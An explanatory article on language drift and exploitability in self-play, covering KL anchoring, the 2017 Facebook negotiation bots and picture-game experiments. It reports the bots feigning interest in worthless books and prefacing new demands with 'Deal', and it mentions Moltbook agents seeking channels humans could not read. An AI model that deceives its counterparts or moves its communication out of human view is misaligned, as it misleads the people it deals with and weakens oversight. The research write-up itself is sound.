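# Language drift in self-play, and anchoring agents to human play as protection against exploitation

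## What are self-play, language drift and exploitability?

In self-play, an agent (a program that chooses actions) practises with current or past copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker. Some of the programs trained this way needed no records of human games.

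Self-play can cause problems when the agent later has to deal with people. Copies of one program can settle on habits that work well among themselves but confuse everyone else. When those habits involve words, the problem is usually called language drift, the gradual loss of human grammar, meaning or usage when training rewards a language-using agent for results. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe the typical course in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Dialogue agents first learn language from human text, then practise a task with each other. Only the task earns reward, so they have no incentive to keep the language intact. The problem became widely known through negotiation bots in 2017.

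A common remedy is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of humans while it pursues reward, as Meta did with Cicero, its 2022 agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy. This addresses ordinary dealings with people. An opponent who studies the agent for weaknesses poses a different problem, which game theorists measure as exploitability.

### Learning a game against oneself

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each possible action in each situation. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three numbers. A player who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). For an agent that writes messages, the actions are words, and the policy gives a probability to every possible next word, given the conversation so far.

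Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward (here +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and shifts probability towards the actions that earned more reward. In self-play, the agent's opponent uses the same policy or an older version of it.

Suppose both copies start out favouring rock. Paper is now the best throw, so both drift towards it, which makes scissors the best throw, and then rock again. A naive learner can cycle like this forever. Better algorithms escape this cycle by averaging. One such algorithm, Hedge, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with how well that action would have done so far. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) recall the standard result that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average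 of Hedge's policies over all of training converges to a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium policy is to play each throw with probability one third.

An equilibrium policy in such a game is safe in a strong sense, and the reason goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Write $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the two players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Then

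$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v^*.$$

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the opponent, knowing it, replies as harmfully as possible. On the right, the opponent commits first. When players may randomise, committing first is no disadvantage, and both sides equal a single number $v^*$, the value of the game. A player who uses an equilibrium policy gets at least $v^*$ on average, whoever the opponent is. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, $v^*$ is zero, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that such a player will not lose in expectation, regardless of the opponent's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium policy plays each throw with probability one third, so any throw against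 it is equally likely to win, lose or draw.

This guarantee holds against any opponent, including one the agent has never played, so self-play can work without human data in chess or Go. The guarantee is modest, though, since a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also averages zero against somebody who always throws rock.

### Why the guarantee fails when players must cooperate

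*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) contains a small game in which agents trained by self-play can fail with new partners. Chance deals a hand, A or B, and only one player sees it. That player makes one of two signals, and the teammates have to act on it. One run of self-play may settle on the first signal for A and the second for B, while another run settles on the reverse. Each team plays perfectly with its own members, but if the signaling player from one run joins the teammates from the other, they misread every signal.

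Both codes are equilibria, and neither is better than the other. Each is a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others follow it too. So it matters a great deal here which equilibrium self-play finds, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium carries the minimax guarantee.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) observed this in richer settings. In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and were penalised for collisions. Two conventions emerged over 20 separate training runs, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent that had learned one scored worse when the researchers put it among nine that had learned the other. In a second game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks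 was the target, using any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Pairs that had trained together did well, but speakers and listeners from different runs could not communicate.

Humans use only a small fraction of these possible conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues give English as the clearest example. An agent that learned from scratch in a cooperative game with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power and memory, because its reward doesn't favour English over the alternatives. Agents can also learn nonverbal conventions that humans don't share. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a cooking game in which the agent comes to expect its partner to bring the onions from the right-hand side, which a human partner has no reason to know.

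Language drift is the same kind of problem, except that the agent starts out following the human convention and then departs from it. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes the drift to speakers and listeners learning at the same time, which leads them to adapt to each other and develop policies peculiar to the pair. It treats this as a fault of self-play in general, not only in language.

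The minimax guarantee requires a game to have two players as well as be zero-sum. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of a map of Europe, is zero-sum overall, but any two players can profit by helping each other against the rest. The game between those two is mixed-motive, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Even in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, they need shared expectations about what a supporting move means and how long a truce lasts, and the minimax guarantee does not cover those expectations.

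### Imitation, anchors and KL divergence

The direct way to give an agent human conventions is to have it copy them. An imitation policy is trained to predict what humans did. The training, also called behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy to give the recorded human actions as high a probability as possible. Such an agent follows human conventions from the start, such as driving on the correct side of the road, but it tends to play badly. Jacob and colleagues point out that in games that need long planning, imitating experts produces policies much weaker than the experts.

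Much of this field therefore relies on a compromise between imitation and reward. Researchers freeze the imitation policy and train a second policy to maximise its reward minus a penalty, which is λ times its distance from the frozen policy. The frozen policy is called the anchor policy, and λ is the anchor strength. A large λ keeps the agent near the anchor, while a small λ lets it move further away to gain reward.

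The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an agent policy $\pi$ and an anchor $\tau$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

For each action $a$, we divide the agent's probability of choosing it by the anchor's and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the agent's probability of choosing that action. The result is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise.

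Take a vocabulary of two words. Suppose that people accepting an offer write "yes" nine times in ten and "deal" once in ten, and that an agent, after some self-play, writes each of them half the time. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.29+0.80=0.51.$$

With λ = 1, the new habit lowers the agent's reward by 0.51 points, so it lasts through training only if it also adds more than 0.51 points. With λ = 0.1, the reduction is 0.05 points.

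The measure is lopsided. An agent that always writes "yes" incurs a penalty of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, although it has dropped a word that people use. An agent that always writes "deal" incurs ln(1/0.1), about 2.30, and one that writes something the anchor gives zero probability incurs an infinite penalty. An anchored agent can therefore easily use a narrower range of language than people do, but it is heavily penalized for favoring language that people rarely or never use.

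Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, also use KL divergence to define language drift formally. They define a model's drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. They put the human distribution first, the reverse of the order above, which gives 0.37 instead of 0.51 in the two-word example. The two figures measure slightly different things and should not be compared. In this order, the divergence is large when a model has almost stopped using words that people use. Measuring the divergence separately for each prompt also matters, because a simple word count would miss an agent that wrote "yes" as often as people do, but to different offers.

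### Measuring the worst case

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given, fixed set of other policies. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy beyond what it would get against optimal play. In the notation of the minimax theorem, following Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, a policy $\pi$ for the first player has

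$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\pi'}u(\pi,\pi').$$

The biased player from the earlier example throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always throws paper beats the rock (0.5) and loses to the scissors (0.25), for an average of +0.25. Always throwing rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always throwing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so paper is the best response. The biased player's worst case is therefore −0.25. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25, or 25 points per hundred rounds. Exploitability is 0 for a player who throws each move a third of the time, and 1, the maximum, for a player who always throws rock.

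Exploitability measures how an agent does against its worst possible opponent, regardless of how hard that opponent is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program with a single losing line. If an opponent can force that line, the program is as exploitable as one that resigns every game. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire tree of possible play, and two-player no-limit poker has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Researchers can instead train an adversary against the frozen agent. The amount the adversary wins is a lower bound on exploitability. If it wins nothing, the agent may be sound, or the adversary may not have trained long enough.

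Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is no single value $v^*$ to measure exploitability from, so researchers apply the term to a whole set of policies and measure how much any one player could gain by switching. A population of cars that all keep left has zero exploitability in this sense, but one of those cars would still be on the wrong side of the road in Paris, where traffic keeps right.

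### Three meanings of "exploited"

People say that an agent "gets exploited" in at least three situations, and an anchor to human play bears on them differently.

An agent may lose even when nobody is looking for a weakness, because it and the people around it do not understand each other. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the minimax guarantee applies. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six agents built from human data underperformed, while a single human-data agent among six DORAs did extremely badly. The simplest reading is that each kind of agent knew its own conventions but not the other's, though the "human" side consisted of programs. This mutual misunderstanding is the failure that anchoring to human play most directly addresses.

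Or people may understand the agent but outbargain it or talk it into bad moves. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested language-model buyers against simulated sellers with hostile or manipulative personas, including one that begged and one that used threats and insults. In the hardest setting, even GPT-5.4 earned close to nothing, while a 30-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to bargain for profit kept a positive surplus. The sellers were also programs, so this is only indirect evidence about bargaining with people, but it suggests that sounding human gives little protection against pressure. Human negotiators sometimes give in to pleading or threats, and a policy that imitates them may well learn to do the same.

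Lastly, someone may train an adversary solely to find a weakness in the agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, a self-play Go program far stronger than any human. Training their adversaries took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. The minimax guarantee did not protect KataGo, because it holds for idealised self-play that has fully converged, and KataGo's had not.

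The amateurs' success suggests that a more human-like KataGo might have been safe against that particular adversary, but an attacker can train afresh against whatever agent it faces, and human play has its own weaknesses. Suppose the rock-heavy player above is a person, and an imitation policy copies that person exactly. An agent with a very large λ would then have the person's full exploitability of 0.25, which self-play without an anchor would have reduced to zero. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found something similar in games where two players can either cooperate or act selfishly. Language models start such games with human-like social norms, and agents trained only for their own reward learned to exploit one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, because it was too cooperative.

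## What happened when negotiation bots were trained by self-play in 2017?

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology released bots that could negotiate with people in English. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes how they trained the bots first to imitate human negotiators and then to win points. In one version of that training, the bots' English deteriorated. The researchers found a workable fix, and their paper mentions the problem only briefly, but it became famous because newspapers reported that summer that Facebook had shut the bots down for inventing their own language.

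### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private point values for the items. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but some items have value for both, so they cannot both score 10. They exchange messages until one of them declares a deal. Each then separately enters the split they think they agreed on, and if the two entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

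This is a mixed-motive game. If one player mostly wants hats and the other mostly wants books, both can do well, but each may gain by hiding what they want.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game with each other. A typical dialogue had six or seven messages of about eight words each. The pairs reached a deal 80.1% of the time, and players averaged 6.0 points.

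The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these dialogues word by word, given one player's item values. They used each dialogue twice, once from each player's side. Because the network learned to predict both players' words, it could write its own messages and predict a partner's replies. A separate part of the network predicted the split from the finished dialogue.

The resulting imitation policy wrote fluent English but bargained badly. In *Deal of No Deal?* (sic), the slides for a talk on the project, Lewis gives an example in which a partner says "I'll take everything" and the bot replies "Sounds good to me!" One reason is that people have only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counteroffer, so any particular acceptance is more probable than any particular counteroffer. A bot that favours probable messages therefore accepts too often.

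### Rewarding points, and losing English

To make the bot bargain harder, the researchers had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it with the points it won. Their learning method, REINFORCE, waits until a conversation is over and then gives credit to every word the learning bot wrote. The word at position $t$ in a conversation of $T$ words receives

$$R(x_t)=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu),$$

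where $r$ is the bot's score, $\mu$ is its average score so far, and $\gamma=0.95$ gives later words more weight. Positive credit makes the word more likely in that context, and negative credit makes it less likely. Suppose a bot that has been averaging 6 points wins 8. The final word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets 2 × 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.72. Every word the bot wrote on the way to a good deal gets some credit, whether or not it helped, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the words were good English.

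When the researchers let both copies learn at once, the bots drifted away from human language. In a sample from Lewis's slides, one bot writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me" until its message is about twenty words long.

It is hard to tell how much these messages meant. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested at the time that repetition might stand for quantity, so that saying "the" five times would mean wanting five of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reads one of the lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" and calls the code efficient. Neither interpretation is backed by a test. Counting also fits the sample poorly, since one bot writes "to me" eight or nine times in a game with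 at most seven items. Its message is more than twice as long as the average human one, which counts against calling the code efficient. There is some evidence that the messages worked, though. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), reprinted from The Atlantic, cites a Facebook spokesperson as saying that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal.

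### A frozen partner and regular doses of human text

The researchers made two changes to keep the bots in English. They froze one of the two copies, so the learning bot practised against the original imitation bot. They also made one supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates, training the learning bot to predict human dialogues again. These supervised updates were a loose anchor that regularly pulled the bot back towards what people wrote, without the explicit penalty that a KL term would put on leaving the imitation policy.

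Freezing the partner prevents two bots from adapting to each other's unusual behavior. But it doesn't force the learning bot to write English, because the frozen bot still has to respond to strings it never saw in training, and some of those responses may favor the learning bot. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up on the same game, describes how bots could earn high rewards by finding uninterpretable word sequences that the baseline model had not seen in training.

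In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues at Stanford reran the 2017 code with a frozen partner but without the supervised updates, then had people bargain with the resulting bot. On a scale from 1 to 5 for reasonable human behaviour, people rated this bot 1.7, the imitation bot 3.8 and other people 4.6. The retrained bot tended to choose an offer and repeat one sentence, such as "i need the ball". Only 33% of its conversations ended in a deal, against 67.3% for the corresponding bot in the original study, which was trained with the supervised updates. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people, but it suggests that a frozen partner is not enough without those updates.

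With both measures in place, the original bots stayed close to human English. Lewis and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On human dialogues the bots had not seen, the imitation bot had a perplexity of 5.47, and the bot trained by reinforcement learning had 5.86.

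These figures can be turned into a KL divergence. Each perplexity reflects both the unpredictability of human language and the model's distance from it, and the unpredictability cancels when one compares two models on the same text. The difference is

$$\ln 5.86-\ln 5.47\approx 0.07$$

per word, with the human distribution first, as in Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift. So reinforcement learning moved the bot a little further from human language. Even this may overstate the damage to its English, as Lewis and colleagues point out, because a bot that has learned to hold out for more will also assign lower probability to the concessions that people make.

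### Planning by simulated conversation

The researchers also gave the bots a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the bot drafted ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulated five complete continuations of the conversation, writing both sides itself, and calculated how many points it would get. It weighted each result by the probability that the network assigned to that split, since a deal counted only if both players entered the same split. Then it sent the candidate with the highest average score.

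In an example from Lewis's slides, the partner has offered the bot one book and wants to keep the rest. If the bot replies "Great deal, thanks!", it gets 2 points in both simulated conversations. If it replies "No way, I need all 3 hats", the simulated partner gives in completely in one conversation, which gets the bot 9 points, and offers a compromise in the other, which gets it 6. The second reply has the higher average, 7.5, so the bot refuses the offer.

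Planning changed the bots' choice of messages much more than reinforcement learning did. The researchers had each bot rank 2,083 human-written messages as possible next turns, then checked how far down the list the person's actual message came. Its average rank was 522 for the imitation bot, 518 after reinforcement learning, 844 with planning, and 860 with both. Planning chose among messages drafted by the same network, so the planning bots still wrote ordinary English but made less typical moves.

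### Strong against a bot, weaker against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four bots, first against the imitation bot and then against people on Mechanical Turk. They told these people that their partners were human, and few seemed to notice that they were bots. Each pair of scores in the table gives the tested bot's average, then its partner's, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

| Tested bot | Score against the imitation bot | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
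|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation bot, the bot with both improvements scored nearly twice as much as its partner and almost always got a deal. Against people, it scored only slightly higher, 4.6 to 4.2, and more than two in five of its negotiations ended without a deal.

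The paper concludes that bots trained for reward outperformed the imitation bot in negotiations with humans. This is true if performance is measured by the gap between the two players' scores. The imitation bot finished 1.1 points behind its human partners, while the best bot by this measure finished 0.4 ahead. But the goal of the game is to maximise one's own points, and that bot's score of 4.6 was no better than the imitation bot's 4.7. The gap changed mainly because its human partners earned 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitation bot's partners. The bot that scored highest against people used planning but no reinforcement learning.

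Failed negotiations account for the strongest bot's low average. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation bot. If it had kept that average while reaching deals as often as the imitation bot, its overall average would have been about 6.1. It probably could not have done both, because the demands that won it good deals also drove people away.

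In one example from Lewis's slides, a person asks for two balls and the book, and the bot replies "I will take the balls and hat". The person explains again, then asks whether the bot is reading the messages, and gets the same sentence back each time. After the fourth repetition, the person ends the negotiation with "No deal". People often preferred walking away to giving in, even though they scored zero without a deal and would have scored more with a bad one.

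He et al. found that a bot trained to imitate people often agrees after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed with a partner who makes no compromises. Reinforcement learning had in effect been searching for a best response to the imitation bot, and repeating a demand works well against a partner that usually gives in. Planning had the same weakness, because the negotiating bot simulated its partner's replies with a network trained on conversations between humans. Those conversations contained few examples of how someone responds to a machine that keeps repeating itself.

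Better English would not have solved this. He and his colleagues also built a bot that learned only which move to make, such as proposing a particular split, and then expressed the move with sentences adapted from human dialogues. People rated it more human-like than the bot that learned word by word (2.8 versus 1.7). But when the researchers trained it to maximise its own points, it too would not compromise, and only 38% of its negotiations in this game ended in a deal.

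Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower a bot's score against people. Yarats and Lewis later tested a more carefully tuned version of the word-by-word bot in new negotiations with people. It scored 5.30 with imitation alone, 6.01 with reinforcement learning and 6.99 with planning, while people scored 6.64. People rated the language of all three versions at about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for other people. The lower score for reinforcement learning in the 2017 table may therefore be partly due to that particular training run, and Lewis's slides describe the method as sensitive to its settings. The habit of repeating demands was harder to remove. In the follow-up, a bot trained with the same mixture of reinforcement and supervised updates sent the same message more than once in 12% of its dialogues.

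### Feigned interest in worthless books

Lewis and colleagues also found what they called deception. In their example, a bot that uses both reinforcement learning and planning negotiates with a human over four books, two hats and one ball. The bot gets 5 points for each hat and nothing for the books or the ball. The human gets 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball.

The bot opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else," which includes four books that are worth nothing to it. The person refuses, saying the ball won't give them anything, which is untrue or at least an exaggeration. The bot then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. This looks like a large concession, as the person now gets the four books as well as the ball, and the person accepts. The bot scores 10, the maximum, and the person scores 6.

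The bot had given up nothing it valued, since both of its offers were worth 10 points to it and it never had to risk losing a hat. If the person had known the bot's values, they might have held out for one hat, which would have given them 8 points and the bot 5.

No one programmed this tactic, but Lewis and colleagues explain how planning can produce it. People in the training data were generally honest, so a bot that only imitates them will rarely write a misleading message. A bot that plans ahead may send one if the simulated conversations that follow it end well. In this example, both offers were worth the same, so planning would favour the greedy opening only if it more often led to a deal in which the bot kept both hats.

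The evidence for deliberate deception is limited. The researchers report numerous cases but no count, and Lewis's slides, which are more careful than the paper, call the bots "apparently" deceptive. A bot loses nothing by asking for everything when some of the items are worthless to it, so an opening like this one could also come from simply asking for as much as possible and then giving up the worthless items. Either way, the bot's first offer gave the person a false impression of which items were valuable to it and made the second offer look generous.

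The bots also had a misleading habit of beginning a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposing different terms. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the partner seldom keeps bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots had learned this pattern and were using it to get their own offers accepted. Yarats and Lewis later found the behaviour only in bots that planned. It worked well on other bots but frustrated people.

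All of these messages were in fluent English, from bots that the researchers had deliberately kept close to human language. Language drift and deception are therefore separate problems. Drift makes a bot hard to understand, but the bot in the example could mislead its partner only because the partner understood it. Keeping an agent's vocabulary and grammar human does little to stop it from being misleading, especially since people also bluff when they bargain. According to the spokesperson cited by Nextgov, some versions of the bots also stayed readable but learned bad strategies.

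### Did Facebook shut the bots down?

Facebook announced the research in a blog post in June 2017. According to the post, the researchers froze one bot because, when both were learning, "the agents developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic published a sample within days, and the business magazine Fast Co. Design ran a longer article in mid-July. By the end of the month, the story had become that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. According to Kahn, Britain's Telegraph reported that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that The Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

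Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so when some experiments produced bots that didn't use English as people do, the researchers stopped those experiments and changed the training. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* and added that the system was an experiment, not part of any product. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) quotes Batra as saying that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI.

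The timing supports the researchers. Their June paper described both the drift and the remedy weeks before the headlines about a shutdown. They had also made their code public, and Yarats and Lewis went on working with the same game.

The claim that the bots invented a language is better supported. It came from Facebook's own blog post, and Lewis told Snopes that the bots had, in some sense, "a simple language" that people found hard to understand. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman thought the word "language" was reasonable in a loose sense, as in "machine language", but doubted that the bots' messages had the word, phrase and sentence structure of human language.

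Some of the corrections introduced a new error. The Register attributed the nonsense to a software bug, and Fast Co. Design attributed it to a programming mistake. According to the researchers, the program did what they had told it to do. Batra told Fast Co. Design, "There was no reward to sticking to English language."

Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted about wanting private channels where humans could not read their messages. Kahn points out that the cause was probably different. Reinforcement learning caused the 2017 drift, but the language models on Moltbook were no longer being trained, so they could not learn new habits from being rewarded for their conversations. They were more likely echoing their training text, which includes a lot of science fiction and, as Batra noted, probably news coverage of his experiment.

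## Why does language drift, and what exactly changes?

In self-play, as with the 2017 bots, an agent earns its reward when its partner responds to a message with the right action, whether or not a person would have understood the message. Any code the two agents share therefore earns them as much reward as English would.

### Swapping two words

The simplest illustration is a signalling game, a type of game the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the version in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021), an instructor agent sees either a triangle or a square. It sends the message "push red" or "push blue" to an executor agent, which cannot see the shape. The pair scores if the executor presses the red button for a triangle or the blue button for a square.

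If both agents use the messages in their English sense, they get every round right. If both swap the two meanings, the instructor writes "push blue" when it sees a triangle, and the executor presses red when it reads "push blue". Every triangle still leads to the red button, so the pair still gets every round right. But a person in the executor's place would press blue and get every round wrong.

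Agents usually start out imperfect, and drift can begin while they are still learning the task. One agent may happen to use a word oddly before a success, and training may then reinforce that use. A partner that is learning at the same time can adapt to it. By contrast, a pair that already played perfectly in English would lose points if either agent changed a meaning on its own.

Sullivan and Koller make a similar distinction for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They prove that there is no upper limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language when only the final answer earns reward, whereas training on a fixed body of text sets a limit. The lack of a limit is partly due to their use of KL divergence to measure drift, which would also be very large for a model that wrote the same plain English sentence every time.

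The researchers argue that whether a model drifts depends on whether the task is new to it. A model that can already do the task only has to become more reliable, while one that has to discover new behaviour may also pick up new ways of writing. They tested this on three small models and a set of school mathematics problems, by having other models guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. Two of the models could solve few of the problems beforehand, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. It was also harder to follow for copies of the same model from other reinforcement learning runs, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. The third model could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no difference. This evidence is early, since it comes from three models and one dataset.

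### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, by Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman of DeepMind, sorts drift into three kinds.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar relative to natural language. One agent described a picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". The strings of "to me" from the 2017 bots are another example.

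Semantic drift means that a message no longer literally matches what it describes. For example, one agent wrote "the tent is in the tree" after it had begun to use "tree" to mean the ground. The swapped buttons are another example.

Pragmatic drift is a gap between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker assumes the listener will interpret it. The message may still be grammatical and true.

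The first two kinds come from Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019). *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* illustrates why grammar alone is not enough. An agent required only to produce plausible English could come to use "democracy is a political system" to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion", as long as its partner understood the meaning.

### A picture game with human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues measured all three kinds of drift in a game where a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The pictures came from a set of 10,000 artificial scenes with characters such as Mike and Jenny, and people had written about six captions for each scene. The researchers trained most of the speakers together with an agent listener. To test each speaker, they put people in the listener's place and collected 400 judgements.

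The table gives results for pairs of similar pictures, where random guessing would be right half the time. In a separate check, people who received a well-chosen human caption picked the right picture 97% of the time. The last column is the log-probability that a separate model of English assigned to the messages, and values closer to zero mean more fluent messages.

| Speaker | Success with its agent listener | Success with people | Fluency |
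|---|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 98% | 50% | not given |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captioning model retrained for reward | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reward and captioning practice, captioning weighted lightly | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Reward and captioning practice, weighted equally | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Reranker that scores captions directly | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
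| Reranker that models the listener | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The agents that invented their own code understood each other almost perfectly, but people could only guess what they meant. Retraining the captioning model for reward made it better with its partner and much worse with people. Adding a KL penalty, an anchor of the kind described earlier, repaired most of the grammar, but people still did worse with this model than with the original captioning model, which was never trained for reward. Mixing in captioning training gave a similar result. In all four cases, training for reward could change the network that produced the words.

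The two rerankers avoid this. They keep the captioning model frozen and use it to draft 20 captions of the target picture. A second, smaller network then learns from reward which of the 20 to send. Reward therefore affects what the agent chooses to say but not how it puts sentences together. One reranker scores each caption directly. The other estimates which picture a listener would choose after reading the caption, and weighs that against how natural the caption is. This second version reached 86% with people and was the only speaker in the table to beat the plain captioning model by a statistically significant margin.

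Reranking works only if at least one draft suits the situation. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general-purpose language model, whose drafts might have little to do with the task.

### Good English with a private meaning

Reranking does not rule out pragmatic drift. To isolate this drift, the researchers replaced the drafts with captions that people had written for the target picture, so everything the speaker sent was fluent and true of the picture. They then used reward to train more and more of the two agents.

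When reward changed only the speaker's choice of caption, the agent listener was right 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When reward could also change how the speaker processed images, the agent listener was right 92% of the time and human listeners 90%. When reward could change image processing in both agents, the agent listener's accuracy rose to 96% and human listeners' accuracy fell to 88%.

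In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the agent listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had learned to use the sentence for something narrower, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the picture had darker pixels.

They call pragmatic drift the most severe kind, although the damage here was modest. People scored four percentage points lower, which is close to the margin of error if these tests also used 400 judgements each. Structural drift did far more damage in the earlier comparison. The case for calling pragmatic drift severe is that it can persist when the language is otherwise perfect, and is the hardest kind to detect automatically. A program can check grammar and compare a caption with a picture, but to find pragmatic drift it would need to predict how a person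 would interpret the message in that particular game.

### What invented codes look like

People could not understand the code that agents invented from scratch in the picture game. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied how such codes work and when they start to resemble language in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. They looked in particular for compositionality, which lets a person who knows the words "red" and "square" describe a red square without ever having seen one.

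Their game has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. An answering bot sees one object. A questioning bot has to name two of the object's attributes, for example colour and shape, and only the questioning bot knows which two. Each bot sends one symbol per round, for two rounds. The researchers trained the bots on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

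In the first experiment, each bot had 64 symbols. The answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own two-symbol code name. This worked for every object in training, but new objects had no code name, and the bots got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

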